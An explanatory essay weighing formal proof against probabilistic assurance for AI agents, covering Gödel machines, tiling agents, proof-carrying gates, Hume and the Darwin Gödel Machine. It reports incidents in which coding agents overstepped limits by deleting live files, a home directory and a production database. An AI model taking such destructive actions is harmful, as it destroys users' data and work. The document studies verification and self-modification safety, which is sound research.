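# Can an artificial agent's reliability rest on proof alone, or must it be stated in degrees of support?

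## Proof, reliability and degrees of support

An artificial agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions by itself. Current agents delete files, manage databases, and write and install other programs. People who build or use an agent need a good reason to rely on it, and so does the agent when it rewrites part of its own code. Researchers in computer science, engineering and philosophy disagree about whether that reason must be a mathematical proof, or whether support for an agent's reliability always comes in degrees and stops short of certainty.

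Suppose an agent clears old files from a shared computer every night and must never delete a file that a running program needs. It identifies those files using a dependency index, a table that records which program needs which file. An engineer who has analysed the code might prove that, if the index is accurate, the agent deletes no needed file in any run. A colleague who has watched the agent might make a graded claim that the chance of deleting a needed file is at most one in a thousand per run.

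Such accidents do happen. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a coding agent was rebuilding a test copy of a developer's files when it found 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. It followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another case, in which Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a script to clean up temporary folders without touching files in use. While testing the safeguards, the agent correctly flagged his home directory as a dangerous target, but it then deleted the directory while cleaning up after the test, because the code used the same variable name for both steps.

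### What a proof about the agent covers

A proof is a derivation in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are true, and the premises are whatever the derivation assumes. For the file-clearing agent the core of it is short:

1. The agent deletes a file only if the index has no entry marking that file as needed.
2. If a live program needs a file, the index has an entry marking it as needed.

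Suppose the agent deletes some file. By (1) the index has no such entry for it, so by (2) no live program needs it. The engineer's version of the claim makes (2) a condition within the conclusion, introduced by "if", so only (1) has to be established from the code. Establishing (1) still takes further premises, for instance that the processor executes instructions as its manual describes and that the proof-checking program has no faults. "Accurate" also has to mean accurate at the moment of deletion. If a program that needs the file starts between the lookup and the deletion, the agent will delete a file in use even though the index was right a second earlier.

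Logicians call an argument valid when its form rules out true premises with a false conclusion. Validity leaves open whether the premises are in fact true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* has a nice case: if toasters are golden, and whatever is golden can travel in time, then toasters can travel in time. Nothing is wrong with the form. A valid argument whose premises are also true is called "sound", and only a sound argument establishes its conclusion. (Mathematical logic has another use for the word, in which a whole formal system is sound if it yields no false theorems. Discussions of whether an agent can trust its own logic use it that way.)

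The loss of the 48,218 files fits the toaster pattern, though nobody had written out a proof. One plausible reconstruction of the agent's reasoning is that everything in these folders belongs to the test copy, the test copy is disposable, and so everything in these folders is disposable. This argument is valid, but the junctions made its first premise false, and checking the steps would not have revealed that.

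A specification formally states what the agent must or must not do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) combine it with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate. They point out that without a world model, one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and its outputs, such as "The agent issues no delete command for a file marked in the index." To prove a claim about an outcome in the world, such as "No live program loses a file it needs," one has to describe the disk, the other programs, and what a delete command does to them. The result then applies to the actual computer only as far as the description is accurate.

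Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports an accident in which an agent lacked first a description of the existing servers and then a constraint protecting them. Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent to set up a website through Terraform, a tool that builds and destroys whole server installations from a written description. He had forgotten to supply the file recording what already existed, so the agent built duplicates. When he supplied it, the agent had a full description of the servers, including those of a second, live site, but nothing prohibited it from destroying them. It issued a "destroy" command that wiped both sites and a database holding two and a half years of records, which Amazon's support staff helped restore within about a day.

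The scope of a specification also matters. Even a correct proof about Guillemot's clean-up script would not have saved his home directory, because the destructive command was in the test code around the script.

### What a graded claim needs

Reliability is how dependably an agent does what it should under stated conditions. Engineers usually express it as a probability of success or failure. The US standards institute NIST adopts an international definition that also specifies a period of time. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) accept a reliability claim as meaningful only if it has a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions to which the claim applies) and documented evidence.

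By that standard, "at most one in a thousand per run" is still incomplete. It leaves open whether a deletion counts as a failure if a backup restores the file within a minute, and whether the figure holds for disks with junctions. The evidence also goes out of date, so Pan and colleagues want affected parts retested whenever the model, a tool or the workflow changes. They also refuse to compute rates from incident reports that lack a denominator, which applies to the three accidents just described. Those reports show some of the ways agents delete the wrong files, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens because they don't count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

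A failure rate alone also doesn't show how severe the failures are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score an agent's safety as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity, with severity ranging from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one. If one agent deletes a trivial file in one of every 1,000 runs and another deletes a database just as often, their scores are 0.99975 and 0.999. These scores differ by less than 0.001, which may help explain why Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall average and treat any decline in it as a separate, hard constraint.

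Reliability in this sense is also distinct from capability. In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

### Frequency, credence and support

A probability of "one in a thousand" can mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes a physical concept of probability, which applies to systems in the world whatever anyone thinks, from a person's degree of confidence and from the degree to which evidence supports a statement.

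Read as a frequency, the figure means that, over many runs under the stated conditions, no more than one in a thousand ends in a wrongful deletion. This is a fact about the agent and the computers it runs on, whether or not anyone has counted. Credence is the degree of belief someone actually has. An operator may be 99.9% confident that tonight's run will go well, and a nervous colleague only 95% confident, about the same program. A degree of support is how strongly a body of evidence and argument favours a statement, and on the usual understanding a test log supports the claim equally well whoever reads it. In practice the three can easily differ, although some philosophers think that one of these concepts is basic and the others reduce to it. For example, if the program is deterministic and tonight's disk and index are fixed, the run will either delete a needed file or not, and exact repetitions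 would give a frequency of 0 or 1. The operator, who does not know what is on the disk, can still reasonably have a credence of one in a thousand that it will.

A forecaster is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. An agent that reports 99.9% confidence every night and fails one night in a thousand is perfectly calibrated, but it gives no warning before it fails. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher before successes than before failures.

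None of this exactly matches the contrast between proof and degrees. A person can be completely convinced of something without a proof, and can still doubt a finished proof. A proved claim can also include a probability, which is separate from how strongly the claim is supported. An engineer might derive, from premises about how often the index contains errors, that wrongful deletions occur in at most one run in a thousand, and the derivation would be as strict as any other. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both systems guaranteed to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

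### Three rules of probability

Anyone who treats degrees as probabilities takes on some elementary rules. Write P(A) for the probability of A.

- Probabilities run from 0 to 1, and whatever is bound to happen has probability 1.
- If A and B exclude each other, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). A run either contains a wrongful deletion or does not, so if the probability of one is 0.001, the probability of a clean run is 0.999.
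- The probability of A given B is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than 0.

Conditional probability can identify failures concentrated in one kind of case, which an overall rate can conceal. Suppose one run in a thousand takes place on a disk with junctions, and the agent fails on all of those runs and on no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.001, but its probability of failure given junctions is 0.001 / 0.001 = 1. An agent that fails at random on any disk can have the same overall rate, but its probability of failure given junctions is still 0.001, so it is far more reliable for someone whose disk has many junctions.

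Rearranged, the same rule gives P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). If one night's result doesn't change the next night's probability, the probability of a run of clean nights is the product of the nightly probabilities. An agent with a 0.999 probability of making no wrongful deletion on any given night then has a probability of 0.999 to the power 365, or about 0.69, of going a year without one. That leaves roughly a 31% chance of at least one wrongful deletion during the year. Whether the agent should delete also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

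Philosophers dispute whether every degree of support must obey these rules, and some formal theories drop the addition rule or replace single numbers with intervals. When applied to sentences, the rules also require probability 1 for every logical truth, including theorems nobody has proved yet, which is a problem for any reasoner with limited time.

### Outsiders' trust and the agent's own reliance

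Suppose the file-clearing agent writes a faster version of the code that reads the index. The agent must decide whether to replace the old code with it, and its operators want to know whether they can leave the machine running overnight. People debating proof often treat these two questions as one.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, discuss both how outsiders can trust a system and how an agent can trust its successor. They argue that for very capable systems, even extensive testing combined with a gut feeling that the system will keep working outside the tests is not enough. People also need to understand precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. They also observe that an agent cannot vet a smarter successor by working out what it would do in every situation, because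 a successor that could be predicted this way would not be smarter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same problem for an agent and its future self, which the agent must trust to pursue its goals without being able to predict exactly how.

This requires more than approving single actions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes accepting another agent's judgement about one action from delegating action to that agent, which means affirming in advance every such judgement it might make. For the file-clearer, this is the difference between accepting one deletion the new code proposes and installing the code.

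*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models the decision as a gate that accepts or rejects proposed changes to an agent. It proves that, with no bounds on the programs involved, no computable gate can guarantee both that it accepts only improvements and that it accepts all of them. If evaluation is bounded and the budget of proposals is finite and known, exhaustive checking makes a workable gate possible. The paper calls the guarantee of accepting only improvements "reliability", so reliability in this sense is all-or-nothing, unlike the engineers' rate.

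Outsiders can use resources that the agent may lack, such as pooled logs from a thousand computers or the added premise that the agent's logic is consistent. Soares and Fallenstein explain that an agent reasoning inside a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove that system consistent, and so has trouble vouching for a successor that reasons the same way.

One could accept both *Provably safe systems* (2023) and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) without contradiction, although they appear to disagree, because the first is about what humans may rely on and the second is about the agent's own reasoning. *Provably safe systems* argues that humans need not find or even follow the proof, as long as they understand the specification and a proof-checking program of perhaps a few hundred lines. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that an agent has to assume prior probabilities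 for its observations and for the reliability of its memory, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The point about assumed priors probably also applies to the proof humans rely on, wherever that proof has premises about the environment.

There are three main positions on both questions. The first is that only a logical derivation from explicit premises justifies relying on an agent. The second is that every ground for reliance, including a proof, gives a degree of support that falls short of certainty. The third is that proof settles what follows from the premises, while degrees of support express how far the premises themselves deserve to be believed.

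## The view that only proof is good enough

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Utility is a score for how well the machine does, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. Its proofs about its own code depend on the same kind of self-reference.

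### How a Gödel machine changes itself

The machine starts with two programs running side by side, a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver deals with the outside world and may be quite poor at it. If someone built the file-clearing agent this way, the problem solver would clear files every night while the proof searcher looked for better code.

Schmidhuber supplies the searcher with axioms, which are premises it may use without proving them. They cover:

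- the hardware, and how each instruction changes the contents of memory
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting
- the environment, which the axioms may describe only as a set of probability distributions that could be producing the inputs
- the initial contents of memory, including the machine's own program
- the utility function
- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

The searcher tries short programs that build proofs line by line, either by adding an axiom or by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines. Only these instructions can extend a proof by derivation, so a proof can't contain an invalid step. Another instruction copies the observed contents of memory into the proof as a time-stamped theorem, which lets the machine use facts it has observed rather than derived, such as what tonight's index contains.

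A rewrite then happens in three steps:

1. The searcher stores a candidate program.
2. It looks for a proof that switching to the candidate at some time t has higher utility than carrying on with the current program, which would keep searching for alternatives.
3. If it finds one, it checks that t has not already passed, waits, and hands control to the candidate.

The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the candidate doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, and the time needed to install it is negligible compared with the machine's lifetime. Such an improvement may be easy to prove without knowing how much reward the machine will collect.

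The optimality theorem comes from the comparison in step 2. "Carrying on" includes every better candidate the searcher might find later, so the machine switches only after proving that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. Schmidhuber calls such a switch "globally optimal" in this sense.

This is a weaker guarantee than the name suggests. The first problem solver needs no proof, so a machine that starts with code that deletes needed files will keep deleting them until the search succeeds, which could take a very long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-building programs according to a probability assigned to each. If some program could produce the proof quickly, the searcher takes at most a constant multiple of that program's time, but the multiple is inversely proportional to the program's probability. With ten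 instructions to choose from, a program of 20 instructions has probability 10^-20, so the multiple is around 10^20. At a billion steps a second, 10^20 steps take more than 3,000 years. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof for the replacement.

A change can also raise expected utility while making the agent less safe. Suppose the file-clearer gains 1 point for every gigabyte it frees and loses 1,000 for a wrongful deletion. The old code frees 10 gigabytes a night with a 0.001 probability of a wrongful deletion, for an expected score of 10 − 1 = 9. The new code frees 20 gigabytes with a probability of 0.002, for an expected score of 20 − 2 = 18. A Gödel machine that proves these figures will switch, unless it expects to do better by waiting for another rewrite, and switching will double the risk of deleting a needed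 file.

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. But consistent axioms can still be false, and a proved gain is real only if the axioms used in the proof are true.

Schmidhuber also accepts that physical hardware makes errors. He writes that no theorem is certain on such hardware and that statements are true only with some probability. He thinks a probabilistic version of the machine may be the most realistic one. So his demand for proof is mainly a rule about when the machine may change itself. The machine can prove claims about probabilities, and the proof itself can be less than certain.

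### Small risks over many changes

Even tiny risks add up when an agent modifies itself many times, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong about research by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The post therefore favors requiring a proof for each change over testing the new code and installing it when the risk looks tiny. It argues that no modification should carry a significant independent risk of an error that could be catastrophic, such as one in code that affects how the agent represents or interprets its goals. It rejects the idea that the purpose of proof is to provide a feeling of absolute safety.

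If each change independently has probability p of introducing a catastrophic error, the chance of getting through N changes without one is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. With a one-in-a-million risk per change, the chance is e^(−1), or about 37%, after a million changes and e^(−1000), effectively zero, after a billion. For a 99% chance of no error over a billion changes, pN can be at most about 0.01, so the risk per change can be at most about one in 10^11.

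Proofs avoid this if they all use the same premises. Let q be the probability that at least one of those premises is false. If they are all true, every change the agent has proved safe is safe, so the chance of no error is at least 1 − q, however many changes the agent makes. A designer who is 99% confident in the premises can be at least 99% confident that a billion changes will include no error, which would otherwise require a risk of one in 10^11 at every step. The length of a proof matters little for the same reason. A program that checks each line correctly is as dependable after ten billion lines as after ten, though a human reader is more likely to miss a mistake in a longer proof.

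The benefit disappears if something new can go wrong with each change. Suppose that each time, a memory fault has an independent probability r of making the checker accept an unsafe change. The chance of no error is then about (1 − q)(1 − r)^N, and over a billion changes r again has to be as low as about one in 10^11. The post's answer is that early self-modification takes place inside a computer chip, which is a highly deterministic environment. That seems reasonable for the agent's code, but much less so if each change also brings new assumptions about the outside world. To extend the argument to its successors, an agent also needs grounds to trust the proofs they will find, which leads to a problem in logic known as the Löbian obstacle.

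The same arithmetic applies to human judgement. A careful engineer whose mind runs as a computer program might want to improve it through a billion small edits while keeping her values. If she relies on ordinary good judgement, she will probably either end up with different values or stop long before finishing because she can't be confident enough in each edit.

The post concludes only that something like mathematical proof may suit certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of development, and it describes the paper's formal agents as very far from how a realistic AI would work. The argument therefore supports requiring proof for part of what an agent does, but leaves open how the agent should decide everything else.

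### An opponent who looks for the failing case

A different argument applies even to an agent that never changes. A failure rate describes inputs that arrive in some usual way, but an attacker can choose them. Suppose a program accepts any 64-bit input and fails on one in a billion of them. Of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, about 18 billion cause a failure. Users who send random inputs will see a failure once in a billion uses on average, but an attacker who finds one failing input can make the program fail every time. Rarity still gives some protection against an attacker who can only guess, but much less against one who can read the code and work out which inputs fail.

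In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proof is needed against opponents of this kind, including AI systems more capable than any human hacker. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement that is true in every situation where a set of axioms holds can be proved from those axioms. They argue that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find and a malicious one will exploit.

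Tegmark and Omohundro add that people need to see the proof. A system could be safe without anyone having proved it, but people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which a clever opponent can manipulate. They conclude that "the only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof."

If a machine is finite and the axioms describe it completely, the absence of any proof implies a flaw, because one could in principle go through every state and either confirm the property or find a violation. If the axioms leave something open, such as whether the index is accurate, the absence of a proof means only that a violation is possible in some situation that fits the axioms, which may not be the actual computer's situation. Failing to find a proof also doesn't establish that none exists. A kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, too many to check one at a time,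 and there may be a shorter proof that nobody has discovered.

The argument is more convincing about what a proof does when one is available. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same proposal, Tegmark (2023) gives a small example. He and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automated method to extract the algorithm it had learned as Python code, and proved in Dafny, a language for verified programming, that the code adds all numbers correctly. Testing would have covered only the numbers someone tried, but the proof shows that there is no pair an attacker could find that the algorithm adds wrongly.

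The attacker can still target the premises. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this and want hardware that checks a proof before running a program, sensors that detect tampering, and cryptographic keys that the device erases when attacked. They also ask for methods to bound the error when a mathematical description only approximates a physical device, and for proofs that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below a set limit. In the talk, Tegmark proposes making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least". He compares this with drug regulation, which requires figures for side effects. Drug companies get those figures from clinical trials, so the comparison seems to allow a weaker standard than the paper's.

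### Changes that carry their own proofs

Both arguments need a practical way to enforce the rule that nothing runs without a proof. One is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof but doesn't need to be trustworthy, because a false claim won't pass the check.

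Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies this view to programs that modify themselves. Computer scientists call a program's ability to inspect and change itself "reflection", and most of them gave up on its freer forms because they could prove so little about the results. Amin attributes this to checking being out of reach at the time, and argues that proof checkers have since become practical for large systems and that language models can now propose a modification together with a proof.

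In Amin's scheme, a proposer suggests changes to a system, and a gate accepts or rejects them. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program, and only the gate has to be trustworthy. In the worked example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the gate uses the proof checker Lean. Each change must be a "conservative extension", which adds new behaviour without altering existing behaviour.

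One proposal gives a meaning to expressions that use a number as a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The expression (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3, and the gate accepts the proposal because it comes with a proof of conservative extension. Another proposal doubles every numerical result, which would change the value of (+ 1 2) to 6. No such proof exists for this proposal, so the gate rejects it before it takes effect.

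This also shows how checking each change separately can cover a long series of them. If the second version preserves the original's behaviour and the third preserves the second's, then the third also preserves the original's. The same reasoning holds for the billionth change, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as long as the gate works.

The rule can still be a poor choice. If the file-clearer wrongly follows junctions, a repair must change what it does on disks with junctions, so a gate that accepts only conservative extensions will block the repair. A rule that the new code must meet a specification would allow it, and Amin's scheme permits such rules. The scheme also permits weaker evidence than proof, such as a record of how the change behaved in a sandbox (an isolated environment for trying out code), so the gate is compatible with the proof-only view but doesn't depend on it.

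### Errors that shrink, cancel out or get repaired

Critics of the accumulation argument can object that real risks need not be constant and independent. If the risk shrinks fast enough from one change to the next, the total stays small over any number of changes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) keeps the total within a limit δ by allowing a risk of δ/2 at the first step, δ/4 at the second, and δ/2^i at step i. These risks never add up to more than δ, so if δ is 1%, the chance of any error in an endless series of changes is at most 1%.

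Making a risk very small can also take surprisingly little computation. Suppose a randomised check gives the right answer at least two times in three, whatever the proposed change. If we run it N times with fresh randomness and take the majority answer, the probability of a wrong answer is at most e^(−N/18), the bound that *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* uses. So 456 runs are enough to bring it down to one in 10^11, the figure that seemed so demanding earlier.

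A defender of proof can fairly reply that the two-in-three figure must hold for every possible change and the runs must be independent, and that people normally establish both by proving them about the checking algorithm. Running an ordinary test suite 456 times doesn't help if none of its test disks has a junction. The shrinking limits also mean that, under the same bound, each change needs about 12 more runs than the one before, so the billionth would need over 12 billion.

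Risks can also offset each other. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures an agent's safety margin, a catastrophe happens exactly when it reaches 0, and there is no way back from 0. Suppose also that the expected margin after each change is at least as high as the margin before it, which makes the margin a submartingale. Then the chance of never reaching 0 is at least the starting margin, because the expected margin never falls below its starting value, and a quantity that never exceeds 1 can't have an expected value greater than its chance of being above 0. An agent that starts at 0.99 would therefore have at least a 99% chance of surviving a billion changes, even if many of them carried some risk. But the result doesn't provide a way to measure the margin, or any reason to believe that a given change keeps it from falling on average. A defender of proof will ask how anyone can establish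 that for each change.

Some errors aren't fatal either. Suppose backups and later versions of the agent repair 99 of every 100 errors before they do lasting harm. A one-in-a-million risk per change then becomes one in a hundred million, and the chance of getting through a million changes rises from 37% to 99%. But the chance of getting through a billion changes is only about 0.005%. Repair is also least likely for the most serious errors. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but if the error is in the code it uses to recognise errors, it may approve further bad changes and reject the correction.

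The accumulation argument is persuasive for changes to the code that judges other changes or represents the agent's goals, when the agent makes very many such changes and nothing outside it would catch a mistake. Even then, a proof that the probability of error is below a small bound could be enough. The argument doesn't show that an agent needs a proof for everything it changes.

### Safe changes that nobody can prove safe

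The other main objection is that a proof requirement rejects good changes as well as bad ones. Some of this is unavoidable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that if the programs are unbounded, no computable gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, including one it could prove only with more time or memory than it has. He replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. This seems too dismissive, because people regularly install new software because it passed tests, and it is often better than what it replaced.

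A better reply is that an agent doesn't need to judge every possible program, because it writes its own changes and can choose ones that are easy to verify. For instance, it can divide the system's possible states into groups and prove that no permitted step leads from a safe group to an unsafe one. If there are few enough groups, a computer can check every case. The agent misses some improvements this way, but it can still find and prove plenty of others.

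How much the agent gives up depends on what kinds of program people can verify. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objected in 2014 that AI's recent successes had come from moving away from logic and towards statistical learning. Tegmark and Omohundro accept much of this. They expect that powerful systems deployed under their proposal will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They argue that little would be lost, because neural networks' strength is learning, and once a network has learned an algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. The binary addition example shows this working for a very simple task, but it doesn't show that the same method would work for a system that writes software or holds a conversation.

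Refusing a change can also be unsafe. The agent keeps running its old code, which may have the fault that the change would repair, and the proof may come too late. A designer can reduce this danger by proving in advance that one fallback is safe and having the agent use it whenever a proof is missing. The file-clearer could stop deleting files, though the disk would slowly fill up. An agent flying an aircraft can't just stop, so its designers would have to prove that whatever it does instead is safe, which is much harder.

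## The view that all assurance is a matter of degree

An engineer who has finished a proof about the file-clearing agent can still wonder whether she made a mistake. The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that this doubt turns every proof into a matter of probability.

### Hume's two steps

Hume grants that the rules of a science like arithmetic are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them. Anyone who carries out a demonstration should therefore consider how often their reasoning has gone wrong, and can be no more confident in the demonstration than they are that they made no error in it. In Hume's words, "all knowledge degenerates into probability." He points out that a mathematician grows more confident in a new proof each time he goes over it, and more confident again when his friends and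 then the learned world accept it. His confidence could not grow in this way if finishing the proof had already made him certain.

Hume also argues that even the sum of two numbers is only probable. Nobody regards the total of a long column of figures as certain, but the total is reached by adding two numbers at a time, and it would be certain if each of those additions were. A tiny doubt about each addition would be enough to make the total uncertain, since tiny risks add up over a million additions just as they do over a million changes to an agent. Long sums can also go wrong in ways that short ones can't, for instance when someone skips a line, so this argument gives little reason to doubt 2 + 2.

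The limit applies to the demonstration, not to its conclusion, which may have other support. Hume himself observes that merchants structure their accounts to get more security than an accountant's skill provides.

Many philosophers accept this first step. Peter Millican, who calls it the Uncertainty Argument, presents it favourably in *Hume's Pivotal Argument* (2018). The argument assumes little more than that reasoners sometimes err and should take their record of errors into account. It also applies to machines, since a proof checker runs on hardware that can fail.

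Hume's second step is much more controversial. The engineer's estimate of her own error rate also comes from her fallible mind, so she should correct it for the chance that she misjudged, then correct the correction, and so on. Hume claims that each correction lowers her confidence and that endless corrections would leave none. He didn't expect anyone to stop believing things as a result. He says that nature makes people judge just as it makes them breathe, and that the later doubts are too strained to affect the mind much. He took the fact that people keep believing as evidence that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought.

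According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, a survey of how philosophers received the argument, David Stove called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius." The usual objection is that a further doubt need not lower confidence. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that her proof contains a mistake, and that if it does, its conclusion is as likely to be true as false. Her credence in the conclusion is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. She then begins to doubt the 2% figure and decides that the real chance is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The average is still 2%, so her credence stays at 0.99. If she learns that she usually overestimates her chance of making a mistake, her credence rises.

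Even if every round did lower her confidence, the total loss could stay small. If she loses 1% of it in the first round, 0.01% in the second, 0.0001% in the third and so on, she always keeps more than 98.9% of what she started with.

Millican raises the more basic objection that reason doesn't oblige anyone to keep repeating the assessment. He also reports that the regress has recently attracted many defenders. The view that assurance comes in degrees depends only on the first step.

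### Learning without certainty

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended a similar position about empirical statements and called it radical probabilism. C. I. Lewis had argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Jeffrey replied that a person can give every empirical statement a probability below 1 and still learn from experience. His book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) contains a rule for doing so.

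On the standard rule, someone who learns E replaces P(A) with P(A | E), which treats E as certain from then on. Further learning by the same rule can't undo this, because a statement with probability 1 keeps it whatever one learns next. If the file-clearer once records "this disk has no junctions" as certain, no later observation will lower that probability. Jeffrey's rule lets an observation change the probability of E without making it certain:

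P_new(A) = P(A | E) × P_new(E) + P(A | not E) × P_new(not E)

Suppose the agent expects a wrongful deletion with probability 0.5 if the disk has junctions and 0.0005 if it doesn't. A scan of a partly damaged disk leaves it 10% confident that there are junctions. Its new probability of a wrongful deletion is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.0005 × 0.9, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that the scan changed only how likely junctions are, not how dangerous they would be. It also takes the 10% as given, and working out that number is often the harder problem in practice.

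Jeffrey's position concerns empirical statements. He kept the usual mathematics of probability, so the problem of logical truths that nobody has proved yet remains.

### Reasoning that outruns deduction

Soares and Fallenstein argue that ordinary probability theory doesn't cover the position an agent is usually in. They describe a box containing an elaborate chain-reaction machine, which takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. The theory can represent the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box. But it assumes that anyone with a complete plan of the machine knows where the ball will come out, even if working through the plan would take them too long.

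An agent usually cannot work out every consequence of a plan, a program or an observation. Even with the full code and inputs of every program on the computer, the file-clearer might still have to estimate whether one of them will need a certain file tonight. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that almost all of a smarter-than-human agent's reasoning must be like this, so the agent can be highly reliable only if it handles unproved statements well.

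This is a stronger challenge to the proof-only view than Hume's. Hume's doubt is about finished proofs, and better checking can reduce it. But even an agent that never made a mistake in a proof would have to act on many questions before it could prove the answers.

Soares and Fallenstein don't think agents can do without proof, though. Engineers often use formal logic when they need extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software. An agent may likewise need "something akin to formal verification" for critical steps such as potentially dangerous self-modifications, even if it does most of its reasoning in other ways. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that existing techniques could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general in charge of a whole war would be a different kind of problem.

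Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. While considering a grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three of MIRI's papers. One reviewer thought that people most likely "won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems we build", and doubted that principled probabilistic reasoners would have the same trouble vouching for themselves as logical systems do. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with both points and remarked that humans more or less trust themselves most of the time.

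Soares explains that MIRI put so much work into logic, despite this agreement, because logic already provides a precise way to write claims such as "this program outputs 7", which makes it a convenient setting for studying reasoners that can't deduce everything. He expected that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. He also accepts that real agents will rely on heuristics, but replies that if a heuristic approximates a method that wouldn't work, it probably won't work well either. His main disagreement with the reviewers was over how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason, which he thought would be much harder than they did.

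Another reviewer objected that some of MIRI's results guarantee good reasoning only in the long run. The reviewer argued that such a system, with limited computing power, could be certain of something it hasn't proved, while a system that never spots some pattern could be perfectly safe if its stated uncertainties are reasonable. Soares agreed that "the perfect is the enemy of the good" and described the work as filling basic gaps in the theory. The reviewer's point seems right for any agent that has to act soon, because a long-run guarantee doesn't limit how wrong the agent can be when it acts.

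### Benchmark tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a self-modifying agent that tests whether its changes are useful, whereas the original Gödel machine must prove that they are. They consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For instance, a new testing tool may help a coding agent that uses one language model but confuse an agent that uses another.

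Their system starts with one simple coding agent, made of a fixed language model and some Python code that gives it tools. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it passes that stage, and the strongest agents attempt 200.
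4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when the researchers either kept the agent that wrote the changes fixed or removed the archive. The changes also helped with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search hadn't used, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

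An agent can join the archive without being an improvement. Two of the final SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only proven gains would have blocked them. Accepting such agents makes sense in an isolated test environment, where a bad agent can do little harm, but it would be much more worrying if the agent were already deleting files on people's computers.

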